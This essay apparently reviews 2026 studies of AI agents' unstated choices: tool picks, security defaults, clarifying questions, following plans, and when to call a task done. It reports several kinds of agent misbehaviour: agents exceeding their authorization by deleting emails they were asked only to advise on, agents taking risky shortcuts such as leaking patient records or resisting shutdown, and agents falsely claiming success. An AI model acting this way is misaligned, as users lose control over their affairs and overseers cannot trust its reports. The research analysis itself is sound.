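Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, ran a larger test in a narrower field. They gave Anthropic's coding agent open-ended requests in four starter projects: a web application built on the Next.js framework, a Python service, an app that runs in the browser, and a command-line tool. The requests covered 20 categories of software, with five wordings for each, and never named a tool. Three models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, answered each request three times, giving 2,430 answers.

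Ong and Vikati published the study through their company, Amplifying, which helps makers of developer tools measure and improve how coding agents find and use their products (Amplifying, 2026). The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that agents' choices matter.

The most common label was "custom", meaning that the agent wrote the feature itself instead of using an existing product. It accounted for 252 of the 2,073 answers with an identifiable pick, or 12 percent. But custom picks came from 12 categories, while most products compete in only one. They came first in only three of these categories: feature flags (69 percent), authentication (48 percent) and, narrowly, real-time updates (21 percent). Feature flags are switches that turn a feature on for some users.

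An agent asked to "add user authentication" can write the code itself or use a subscription service. Writing the code avoids the subscription and dependence on another company, but someone has to maintain it. The agent chooses without being told how the project's owner weighs these considerations, and the owner may discover the choice only when the code needs repair.

The results offer some evidence on each explanation:

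- The choice depended on the project. For putting an application online, the agent always picked Vercel for the Next.js application and picked Railway 82 percent of the time for the Python service. Technical judgment would produce this pattern, but so would frequency if writing about Next.js often mentions Vercel.
- Some well-known tools rarely or never won. Redux, an established tool for managing an application's data, got none of the 88 picks in its category, although the agent mentioned it 23 times. A simple count of names in the training data would probably have favoured Redux, so if frequency explains this default, recent text or outright recommendations must have counted for more.
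- Newer models picked newer tools. For connecting the Next.js application to its database, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma, released in 2019, 79 percent of the time. Opus 4.6 always picked Drizzle, released in 2022. The project's needs hadn't changed, so the difference came from the models. Opus 4.6 may have judged the tools better or learned from later text.

Ong and Vikati say that they can't separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in the training data. It could help to give the agent Drizzle's documentation under Prisma's name and Prisma's under Drizzle's. If Opus 4.6 still picked the tool called Drizzle, it would be following the name.

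### What the count leaves out

Ong and Vikati had another copy of Claude Code read each answer and extract the main tool. It found none in 357 answers, and in 136 of these the agent had asked a clarifying question, for example about the expected volume of work. The percentages therefore leave out many of the cases in which the agent treated the choice as the user's. For feature flags, 55 of the 80 picks were custom, which gives the 69 percent, but custom picks made up 41 percent of all 135 answers in that category.

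The extraction also made mistakes. A manual check of 50 extractions found about 85 percent correct, and a review of 50 custom picks found about 80 percent genuine. If 80 percent of all custom picks were genuine, about 200 would remain, still more than the 152 for GitHub Actions, the most popular product. Even a perfect extraction would record only what the agent chose, not why it chose it or which tools it never considered.

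### The same question in English and Chinese

In July 2026 the same researchers put 60 questions to three agents in English and in Chinese (Ong and Vikati, 2026, *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*). The questions covered 12 categories of software in which a serious Chinese alternative exists, but none mentioned China. A domestic vendor here is one that sells mainly in mainland China.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
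|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic vendors' share of picks, in English | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Domestic vendors' share of picks, in Chinese | 19.8% | 25.8% | 30.5% |
| Top pick differs between languages | 30.4% | 47.2% | 60.9% |
| Top pick differs between two identical runs | 20.7% | 29.6% | 34.9% |

The last row shows that much of the change in top picks would have happened without a translation. Translation still added about 10, 18 and 26 percentage points, and the rise in domestic vendors' share is much clearer.

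Technical judgment explains part of this, if an agent takes a question in Chinese as a sign that the users are in China. Google's push notifications don't reach Android phones there, and many customers pay with Alipay. Chinese vendors made up more than half of the Chinese-language picks for text messages and notifications, where Western services often fail in China, but none of the picks for search. When a question called for a particular kind of distributed database, all three agents picked TiDB every time in both languages. TiDB is a Chinese-founded product with users worldwide.

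But the agents may also name Chinese products because those products appear more often in Chinese text. Stating the users' location in both languages would separate the explanations. If the agents made the same picks for an app for Chengdu whether the question was in English or Chinese, they would be responding to the location. If they still picked Alipay when asked in Chinese about an app for Ohio, its frequency in Chinese text would be the more likely explanation.

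In one category, the agents could recommend their own makers. Asked which language model an application should use, Claude Code named Anthropic in all 60 answers. Kimi named its maker in 57 percent of its Chinese answers and GLM in 48 percent, but neither did so in English. Each model ran in its maker's harness, with a system prompt that the researchers couldn't see. The models may favour their makers, or they may have been following an instruction about which product to use. Running each model in another company's harness would distinguish between these explanations.

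The extraction was more reliable than in February. Two coders independently read 60 sampled answers and agreed on the main pick in 59. Recording only the top pick still loses information, because more than half of Kimi's and GLM's Chinese answers, and 28 percent of Claude's, gave separate advice for domestic and overseas users, leaving the choice of market to the developer.

### Security features that nobody requested

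Some defaults are not visible even when the software works. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build the same web application in six steps. The prompts specified features such as login and file uploads but left most security details open. Each agent built the application three times on Next.js and three times on FastAPI, a Python framework. Ong and Vikati then ran 33 scripted tests with fixed conditions for passing, so no language model had to interpret the results.

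Both agents had to scramble stored passwords so that a thief who copied the database couldn't easily read them. Claude Code installed the bcrypt package all six times. Codex used methods built into the programming language, PBKDF2 in Python and scrypt in the Next.js version. All three methods are sound, so technical quality alone doesn't determine the choice.

Codex's choice had a different name in each language, but it never needed an extra package. This is modest evidence that Codex prefers built-in code, rather than repeating one name out of habit. Codex was less consistent with login tokens. It used an outside library in three sessions and wrote its own code in two, and the remaining session was unclear. Ong and Vikati tested complete products, so the harness could also have caused the pattern.

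Neither agent limited repeated login attempts, although a limit makes passwords harder to guess. They rejected very weak passwords in only 3 of the 12 sessions. A limit can lock out someone who has forgotten a password, so how strict to make it is a matter of judgment, but few owners would knowingly allow unlimited guesses. The agents may have treated security measures the user didn't request as outside the task. Adding a sentence saying that safety matters more than speed would test this. If limits then appeared, it would show that the agents could have added them before but left them out by default.

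The framework's developers made some of the security decisions. On the 25 tests of stated requirements, Claude Code scored 96 percent with FastAPI and an average of 73 percent with Next.js, and Codex scored 92 and 75 percent. About half the gap came from six tests of things FastAPI handles automatically. The Next.js scores ranged from 56 to 92 percent, so three sessions per agent are too few for a close comparison.

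Agents also received no security guidance in a separate test by the vendor DryRun. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, DryRun had Claude, Codex and Gemini add features to a browser game in which its first scan had found no security issues. The final scans found eight issues in Claude's version, six in Codex's and seven in Gemini's. Most owners would presumably want such flaws fixed, so the flaws are better evidence of poor technical judgment than of differing values.

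### Assuming a missing fact or checking it

An agent may also have to decide whether to act on a guess. In the coin-hunting experiment by Huang and colleagues, the bold agents, which guessed how the rooms connected, succeeded about as often as the cautious ones and were more efficient but less safe. Without statistics about the rooms, the bold agents saved few calls to the language model and failed far more often.

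The researchers told the models which approach to follow, so the experiment doesn't show which one the models prefer. The models mostly obeyed. More than half of the bold agents' plans used connections the agents hadn't observed, while the cautious agents' plans used almost none.

A further test let the model choose between boldness and caution, which came closer to measuring its default. In one version, the model described the problem in a formal language and a conventional planner solved it. Given the choice, Gemini-3-Flash performed much like the agent with bold instructions and made the same kinds of errors, including inventing connections based on the statistics.

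All three explanations fit this result. Gemini may favour fewer calls, or its training data may contain many complete plans and few that stop to check. Guessing was also reasonable because failures in the simulation were harmless and the statistics were accurate, as Huang and colleagues had calculated them from the test problems themselves. Supplying false statistics and stating a heavy penalty for each failure would test technical judgment. A model with good judgment should then become more cautious.

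In a second set of tests, on household tasks, the cautious agents that used the formal language failed more often than the bold ones, so caution did not always make the agents safer.

An agent can check a missing fact by looking in the next room, but it can learn how much a traveller would pay to save an hour only from the traveller or a record of past choices. Asking the traveller may not solve the problem.

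### Shortcuts and forbidden plans

In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models as agents in scenarios where nobody requested anything harmful. In one example, an agent in an overwhelmed hospital can send patient records to an outside service to process them faster. On average, the agents took a risky action in 20.9 percent of scenarios. The researchers call this intrinsic value misalignment, meaning unethical behavior that neither a malicious request nor a technical fault explains.

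That figure is weak evidence of how models choose between acceptable plans, because each scenario is designed to offer at least one safe action and one that breaks an ethical norm. For example, a user who asks for a summary of patient records is not leaving the model to decide whether to leak them.

The results on shortcuts are closer to the question. Agents took the risky action in 26.0 percent of scenarios that tempted them to save effort, compared with 15.8 percent of those about resisting shutdown or restrictions. In a manual review of 20 risky cases, Chen and colleagues found that 16 put a secondary aim such as efficiency or convenience ahead of safety. Agents that put speed ahead of safety may also favour speed when choosing between two acceptable plans, but the study didn't test that.

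Small additions to the prompt changed GPT-4.1's behaviour. It took the risky action in 25.75 percent of scenarios when instructed to tolerate risk and in 17 percent when instructed to avoid it. A default can therefore depend on a sentence in the prompt that the user never sees.

The way researchers present a choice also affects what a model chooses. GPT-4.1 picked the risky action 13.5 percent of the time when Chen and colleagues described a safe and a risky action and had it pick one, and 20 percent of the time when it acted in the full scenario with tools. The everyday-task study also relied on answers to described choices, so an agent that books flights might choose differently from a model that only says which flight it would take.

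The same scenarios could test choices between acceptable plans if the researchers replaced the forbidden action with a permitted one that was faster but less thorough. In the hospital scenario, the agent could write brief summaries for every patient or full ones for only the most urgent cases. Varying the number of patients and the time saved would show how much thoroughness the agent gives up for speed. A doctor on the ward could then judge whether that tradeoff is right.

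## Experiments on asking the user or showing the plan

An agent that reaches an open choice can assume an answer, ask the user, or stop. Suppose it is about to book the 90-dollar bus from Phoenix, which takes an hour longer than the 130-dollar one, and there is a 30 percent chance that the traveller values an hour at 70 dollars. The slow bus would then leave the traveller 30 dollars worse off, so assuming has an expected loss of 9 dollars. Asking is better if the interruption would bother the traveller less than losing 9 dollars. Stopping loses the whole value of the trip, so it makes sense only if nobody can answer and guessing would be even worse.

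Let *p* be the probability that a guess is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong guess, and *c* the burden of asking a question. Asking is better than assuming when *pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*. The probability is factual, but *L* and *c* depend on what the user cares about. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) divide the burden of a question into the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the trust the agent loses by asking too much.

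### Removing information from long tasks

Pu and colleagues start with tasks that have complete instructions. A language model splits the instructions into pieces, each concerning the goal, a constraint, an input such as a file, or the context. It scores each piece from 0 to 1 on how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it, and ranks the pieces by

criticality × (1 − guessability).

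A spending limit scores 1 if an agent needs it and can't guess it, and 0.5 if the agent could partly guess it. The program deletes one or two pieces of information from the task, and agents try the incomplete version several times. These trials show whether agents always fail without the information, sometimes succeed, or reliably fill it in. The researchers discard cases where the deletion only creates a different task, as when "users between 18 and 34" becomes "users".

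The benchmark contains 285 incomplete tasks. In half of the experiment, agents can question a simulated user, a language model that has the original instructions. The simulated user answers questions about the deleted pieces and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgment. The table shows results for four of the five models on 100 tasks that involve using software tools. A task counts as completed if at least one of three runs succeeded.

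| Model | Complete instructions | Incomplete, can't ask | Incomplete, can ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The size of the initial drop is weak evidence about everyday requests, because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had completed at least once, and chose the deletions so that half of the incomplete tasks were ones agents had always failed. The recovery is more informative, and it depends on whether a model asks the user. On 100 programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent of runs and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 percent. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent of runs and its success rate did not rise, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

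Asking more questions didn't always lead to more success. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points on the tool tasks, but Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 only 0.07.

Pu and colleagues also varied a note in Sonnet's prompt about how busy the user was. When the note described someone waiting to answer, Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and being able to ask raised its average task progress by 25.6 points. When the note described a busy executive, Sonnet asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. Whether the additional 8.9 points justify 142 more questions depends on whose time the agent is using and what the tasks are for.

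The benchmark tests missing information that has a known answer. If an agent asks whether saving an hour is worth 40 dollars and the original instructions don't cover it, the simulated user tells the agent to decide. This increases the number of questions counted but doesn't improve the score, even though a real traveller might want to be asked that question most.

### Noticing that a choice is open

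An agent can ask about a choice only if it treats the choice as open. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models sets of ranked preferences and asked them questions, only some of which the rankings settled.

Suppose a traveller ranks four features of a bus in this order: a direct route, legroom, a power socket and wifi. One bus has the direct route and wifi, and another has legroom and a socket. The ranking doesn't settle which bus is better, because the first has both the highest-ranked feature and the lowest. In almost every comparison of this kind, all four models chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when it contained one item and the other contained 20. Only a small share of the answers mentioned that favouring the top-ranked item was an assumption.

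When the preferences came as a list of pairwise comparisons, the models had to infer some answers from chains of comparisons. For example, a traveller who prefers trains to buses and buses to flights also prefers trains to flights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave an answer when no such chain existed. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B often missed existing chains, and an agent with that fault would ask users about things they had already settled. Offering "not enough information" as a multiple-choice option helped Gemini recognize open questions, but it led Claude to choose that option for questions that had an answer.

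In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has an agent report two numbers before each action. The first, action confidence, is how likely the action is to help, given the agent's reading of the request. The second, request uncertainty (*u*), is 0 if the request is complete, 0.5 if the user probably has a preference that the request leaves out, and 1 if critical details are missing. An agent that reported only one confidence number might give 0.4 either because a shop sells fifty similar shirts or because the user never gave a size, but only the missing size calls for a question. With two numbers, the agent asks whenever *u* reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

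Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks. He made half of the tasks incomplete, for instance by changing a request to "put a mug somewhere". He scored the questions with F1, which penalizes needless and missed questions equally. On the household tasks, the average F1 was 73 percent higher than for agents with a single confidence figure. Averaged over five benchmarks, task success fell from 28.6 to 27.0 percent. Matsnev attributes the fall to the longer prompt, though chance could explain a difference this small.

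The threshold had a large effect on the household tasks, as two of the models show.

| Model | Threshold | Incomplete requests that led to a question | Questions that were about incomplete requests | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 62% | 90% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.5 | 48% | 94% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.75 | 4% | 99% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.25 | 98% | 55% | 13.8% |
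| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.5 | 93% | 59% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.75 | 98% | 80% | 34.8% |

If *u* were the true probability of a wrong guess, the right threshold would be *c*/*L*, and a threshold of 0.5 would mean that asking a question is half as bad as making a mistake. But *u* is the model's own rating, not a measured probability. At a threshold of 0.75, GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking while DeepSeek asked about nearly every incomplete request, so a designer has to calibrate the threshold for each model as well as decide how bad a mistake is.

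Calling an instruction "incomplete" also involves an unstated judgment. Matsnev's test counts "put a mug somewhere" as incomplete because he removed the destination. Someone who says it at home may not care where the mug goes, and would find it tiresome to be asked.

### What the user took for granted

Users also leave things out of their requests because they think there is no alternative. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, by Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro, so they expect to cross the river and pass through the city centre, which they want to see. The agent plans a metro trip that skips both.

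Their method treats such places as candidates for unstated subgoals. Here a bottleneck has to lie on every route to the goal, not just on many. The agent considers a set of possible models of the user's beliefs and finds the bottlenecks in each. If it can visit all of them on one route, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks about one candidate at a time, and stops when it can visit everything still in question or when the user wants something that it can't deliver. The expected number of questions, starting with candidate *s*, is

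1 + P(wanted) × *V*(yes) + P(not wanted) × *V*(no),

where *V* is the smallest expected number still needed after each answer.

In this invented version, the candidates are the bridge, the city centre and the port, and the tourist independently wants each with probability 1/2. The bridge is closed. The agent can pass through the centre or the port on the way to the museum, but not both.

- If the agent asks about the bridge first, a yes ends the questions, because no route can satisfy the tourist. After a no, it asks about the centre. If the tourist doesn't want the centre, the agent goes by the port and needs no more answers. If the tourist does, it has to ask about the port. The average is 1 + ½ × 0 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 questions.
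- If it asks about the centre first, it still has to ask about the bridge in most cases, and the average is 2.25.
- Asking about everything takes 3.

Tulli and colleagues prove that it is always optimal to ask first about candidates the agent can't reach. In simulated mazes with 64 cells, their method needed 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck. In a four-room grid of the same size, it saved no questions.

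The guarantee assumes that the possible models cover the user's beliefs and that the user answers correctly. It also depends on a judgment about how heavily to penalize questions. The researchers set the penalty so high that the agent never asks a question to find a shorter route. If it could reach both the centre and the port, it would take the tourist through both, even if the detour added an hour and the tourist wanted neither. The candidates are places to visit, so the method wouldn't discover that someone wants a hospital robot to keep away from sleeping patients.

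### Showing the plan and waiting for objections

An agent could instead write out its plan and let the user object. People often find it easier to recognize what they dislike than to list it in advance. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used 307 household tasks to test how well models revise plans after such objections.

Each task has hidden constraints, which are either facts about the world or the user's wishes. In a task about a creased suit, for example, there might be no iron at home, and the user might want to avoid tools that get very hot. A simulated user reveals a constraint only when a plan breaks it. The agent then revises the plan until it satisfies every constraint. The test ends early if the agent runs out of turns or keeps repeating old mistakes.

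GPT-5 did best of ten models, with acceptable plans for 67.75 percent of the tasks. It satisfied all the constraints on 89.58 percent, so on more than a fifth of the tasks its plan met every constraint but was ineffective, implausible or otherwise poor. It also took 6.2 rounds on average, which is a lot of plans for a user to read for a minor problem such as a creased suit.

Averaged over the ten models, agents went against a user's wish again 0.503 times per task after hearing about it, and against a fact about the world 0.295 times. Their plans conflicted with about 2.4 wishes per round and only 0.9 facts, so they had more chances to repeat a violation of a wish. The difference therefore doesn't show that the models disregard wishes more readily than facts.

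### Whether the agent follows the plan it showed

Approving a plan protects a user only if the agent then follows it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and then work in a standard loop that alternates reasoning and action. The plan stayed in the prompt, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. The table shows how often the agent carried out every checkable step of its plan in order.

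| Type of task | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Web pages (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| Programming | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

On household tasks, Gemma followed about half of its plans with four or five steps but only 5 percent of those with six or seven.

Some departures from the plan are sensible. An agent that finds the cup on the table has no reason to open the cupboard, but skipping that step counts against it. The test also allows any number of extra actions between the declared steps, so an agent could pass after doing things the user never saw in the plan.

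A program can enforce the plan's structure instead. Oota and colleagues built separate programs for four kinds of planning, and task success rose from 48 to 92 percent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on the programming tasks. The best kind of planning on the household tasks tries several plans and keeps the most promising result, so the extra attempts may explain much of the gain. A travel agent can't try several plans this way if the tickets are non-refundable. No users approved plans in the study, so it shows only that an approved plan would need enforcement.

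### Marking what may not change

A user who approves a plan may care much more about some steps than others. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users write constraints in ordinary language and mark each as hard or soft. An earlier version had a slider for strictness, but users didn't know which number to choose or what it would do.

For a family holiday in Venice, taking diabetes medication after meals could be a hard constraint, and a relaxed pace could be a soft one. The system translates hard constraints into formal logic, then translates them back so that the user can check the meaning. It tests each plan with a program that examines every state in the plan. A language model rates the soft constraints from one to five stars. In studies with general users and experts, Lee and colleagues found that marking constraints made participants more satisfied and led them to find the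 system more useful.

The system can drop a condition when it translates a user's requirement. One user required that the cook get a snack during cooking, and the system turned this into a rule that someone provide a snack at some point. A user who reads the translation carefully can delete the rule and try again.

The system generates three plans and ranks them only by how many hard constraints they break. If one plan omits the medication and another omits both the children's long sleeves and the parents' phone chargers, the first ranks higher because it breaks one constraint rather than two. The user can see the violations and choose the other plan, but the ranking gives all hard constraints equal weight. Soft ratings don't affect the ranking, even when plans tie. The checks apply to the written plan, so they don't guarantee that an agent will carry it out.

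### Choices the user never handed over

Agents sometimes make decisions that users had reserved for themselves. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Emily asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes some messages. Emily loses nothing important, but the agent made decisions on which she had asked only for advice.

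The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases and ran four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses. For each task, they specified in advance which actions would exceed the user's instructions. Agents took at least one such action in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. Rates ranged from 10.5 percent for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6 percent for one GLM 5.3 configuration. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3 percent at low effort, 19.1 at high). The rate among completed runs was also 19.1 percent, so completing a task did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its instructions.

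Agents that consulted the user before finishing went too far in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that did not. The association held after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task. But the agents chose when to ask, and the tasks that prompted questions may have had more obvious limits. Running the same tasks with and without a way to reach the user would test whether asking causes the difference. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went too far, while a real person who had already answered many questions might approve some.

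### Deciding what is worth a question

One objection to asking users about everything is that they might as well do the job themselves. Tulli and colleagues tested this objection on 54 people, who compared a robot that asked one well-chosen question with a robot that asked about everything. The second robot asked 22 questions in a tour-guide scenario and five in an office scenario. Overall, 37 people preferred the robot that asked one question and 17 preferred the other, so the majority preference doesn't show how many questions a particular user wants.

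The objection is a good reason to limit questions, but any limit needs a rule for choosing which ones to ask. PGPlanner asked its expert when methods scored about the same, which can raise questions that matter to nobody. A rule based on uncertainty alone can also miss important questions, such as whether to delete someone's emails, because a model may assign high confidence to that step.

A better rule has to include what is at stake, which means estimating *L* for a person whose values the agent doesn't fully know. The agent could ask whether the user wants to hear about a choice, but that question is also an interruption. Someone, usually the designer, therefore has to set the first threshold without asking. None of these experiments recorded how often people step in when an agent works for them day after day.

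Users can make part of this judgment themselves by giving the agent a rule in advance, such as "ask before you spend 20 dollars more than the cheapest fare". The agent would then book the 90-dollar bus without asking, but ask before choosing the 130-dollar one. Because the rule covers only money, the agent could also book the cheapest bus without asking even if it left before the traveller's last evening with a sick parent.

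## When an agent calls a subtask finished: theory and benchmark results

A user can tell an agent when to ask, but few users want a question after every step, so the agent usually decides by itself that a subtask is done and moves on. This requires a completion criterion, which defines what counts as done, and a judgment about whether the evidence shows that the work meets it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that this judgment involves values as well as facts, because someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

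### Three ways to fix a bug

Suppose a bus company's website shows summer departures from Phoenix an hour late because the program wrongly assumes that Phoenix and Tucson observe daylight saving time. The company has two tests, one for a Phoenix departure in July, which fails, and one for a Phoenix departure in January, which passes. A coding agent asked to "fix the bug" could make any of three changes.

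| Change to the program | July test passes | Both tests pass | Cause removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract an hour from every Phoenix departure | Yes | No | No |
| Subtract an hour from Phoenix departures in summer | Yes | Yes | No, Tucson departures are still wrong |
| Correct the clock rule for both cities | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hardly anyone would accept the first change, since it makes the January times wrong. Choosing between the other two depends on the company's plans, which the request doesn't specify. If the company runs buses only from Phoenix and will replace the website next week, the second change may be all it wants. If it is about to open a route from Tucson, it needs the third.

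The criterion also affects how much doubt remains. The agent can find out whether both tests pass by running them, but to decide that the cause is gone, it has to judge that no other part of the program makes the same assumption, and passing more tests can't prove that none does. An agent with a demanding criterion therefore often has to act on a probability.

### How much evidence is enough

*Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (Douglas) begins the history of this problem with philosophers who separated the discovery of ideas from their justification, and reserved justification for reason and evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values enter justification as well. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad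 a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people would demand more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

"This subtask is finished" is a hypothesis of the same kind. Let *p* be the probability that it is true, *F* the cost of stopping too early, and *N* the cost of needless further work. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and continuing has an expected cost of *pN*. (If the subtask is unfinished, continuing adds no cost, because someone had to do the work anyway.) Stopping is better when

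(1 − *p*)*F* < *pN*, which means *p* > *F*/(*F* + *N*).

If wrongly calling a subtask finished is nine times as bad as doing needless work, the agent should stop only when *p*, the probability that the subtask is finished, is above 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. An agent that is 80 percent sure it has removed the cause of the clock bug should therefore keep working in the first case and stop in the second.

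An agent without a stated threshold can still behave as if it had one. If it tends to stop once the probability that the subtask is finished passes 0.6, it acts as though stopping too early were only 1.5 times as bad as doing needless work. Rudner warned that scientists who refuse to pay attention to such decisions make them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

Often the agent can check before it decides, for example by looking in a database or having a second agent evaluate the work. Suppose a check adds a loss of 0.3 and always gives the right answer. With the losses of 9 for stopping too early and 1 for unnecessary work, checking beats stopping when 9(1 − *p*) is above 0.3, or *p* is below about 0.97, and it beats further work when *p* is above 0.3. An agent that is 95 percent sure should therefore check first, even though it has passed the stopping threshold of 0.9.

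### Reporting a probability instead

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that accepting and rejecting hypotheses isn't the scientist's job. Scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. In one of his examples, someone deciding whether to give a child the polio vaccine need only weigh the probability that it is safe against what is at stake. They don't have to accept as certain that the vaccine is safe, though people commonly say that anyone who decides to inoculate does so.

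Rudner had anticipated this objection, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.85 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.85, which also takes a value judgment. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument fails as it stands, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by considering the form in which they have to communicate their results.

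Agents face a similar constraint. Some harnesses accept only "success" or "fail". Even if a harness accepts 0.85, something has to determine whether the next subtask starts. If that subtask is to publish the corrected timetable, the agent either publishes it or doesn't. Jeffrey's proposal moves this yes-or-no decision from the agent to the user or the designer of the harness. They still need a threshold, but it can vary by subtask, since 0.85 may be enough to start drafting an announcement but too little to publish the timetable.

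Errors also compound along a chain of subtasks. If an agent calls ten subtasks finished, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of really being finished, the chance that all ten are finished is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). To be 90 percent sure of the whole chain, the agent would need to be about 99 percent sure of each subtask. Whoever sets the threshold for calling a subtask finished therefore has to consider how many others depend on it.

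### Claims of success that the records contradict

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied false success, which he defines as a mismatch between an agent's claim that a task is complete and the state of the environment. In his example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded 686 dollars, but the database has no record of either. A crash would alert someone, but a false report of success gives the customer no reason to check again.

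The first benchmark, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Advani analysed 9,876 published runs by eight models. He classified the 1,730 failed runs by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot", and found 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A person who read 200 of the clear cases agreed with 91.5 percent of the labels. False successes made up 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to infer that an action must have worked instead of checking.

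The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents use simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. When an agent stops, it can write "success" or "fail" to a database, and tests then check the apps' data. Among 1,879 failed runs in which the agent wrote either, it wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8 percent).

Advani excluded two of the four agent designs from that denominator because they never wrote "fail", and he also excluded runs that ended without a status. The other two designs had 1,042 such runs. If all of them failed, false successes made up about 49 percent of those two designs' failures. The models were also old, with GPT-4o among the newest.

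A user who reads "done" needs to know instead what share of such claims are wrong. We can calculate this from Advani's counts, assuming for tau2-bench that every successful run ended with a claim of success.

| Tasks | Claims of success | Wrong claims | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline and shop | 5,139 | 601 | 12% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 3,623 | 15 | 0.4% |
| AppWorld, two designs | 2,014 | 1,425 | 71% |

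If wrongly accepting a claim of "done" is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, a user should accept such claims only if at most 10 percent of them are wrong. The airline and shop agents just miss that standard, though they would easily meet the one that applies when both errors are equally bad. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also operate the equipment and see whether it worked, which may explain the low figure. Advani cautions that one such domain isn't enough to tell.

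### Why model judges missed false success

Developers often have a second language model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on tau2-bench, measuring how often a judge gave a false success a higher probability of failure than a real success. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. Giving judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't raise the best score.

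Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. In Advani's comparison of false successes and honest failures, judges rated the honest failures as more likely to have failed, although neither group had completed the task. For three judges, the average difference was between 0.27 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

On AppWorld, judges had no closing message that could mislead them. They saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, sometimes with the task. The best score was 0.54. Advani attributes the low scores to judges treating long, complicated lists of calls as signs of success, even when the agent had only read data and changed nothing. Telling judges that reading alone can't complete a task that requires a change raised GPT-4o's score from 0.39 to 0.54 but lowered the other two judges' scores.

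The AppWorld score can't show how well the judges recognize failure. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, but tested them only on false successes and honest failures, so the correct answer was always "no". A perfect judge would have rated every run a certain failure and scored 0.5, the same as guessing. The test can still show that judges rate one kind of failure more leniently than another.

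On tau2-bench, a simple program that learned from the words and word pairs in labelled runs was much better than the judges at catching false successes. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, the program caught 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge caught 13 percent. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, so it is useful mainly where a person or another program can check the flagged runs with little effort.

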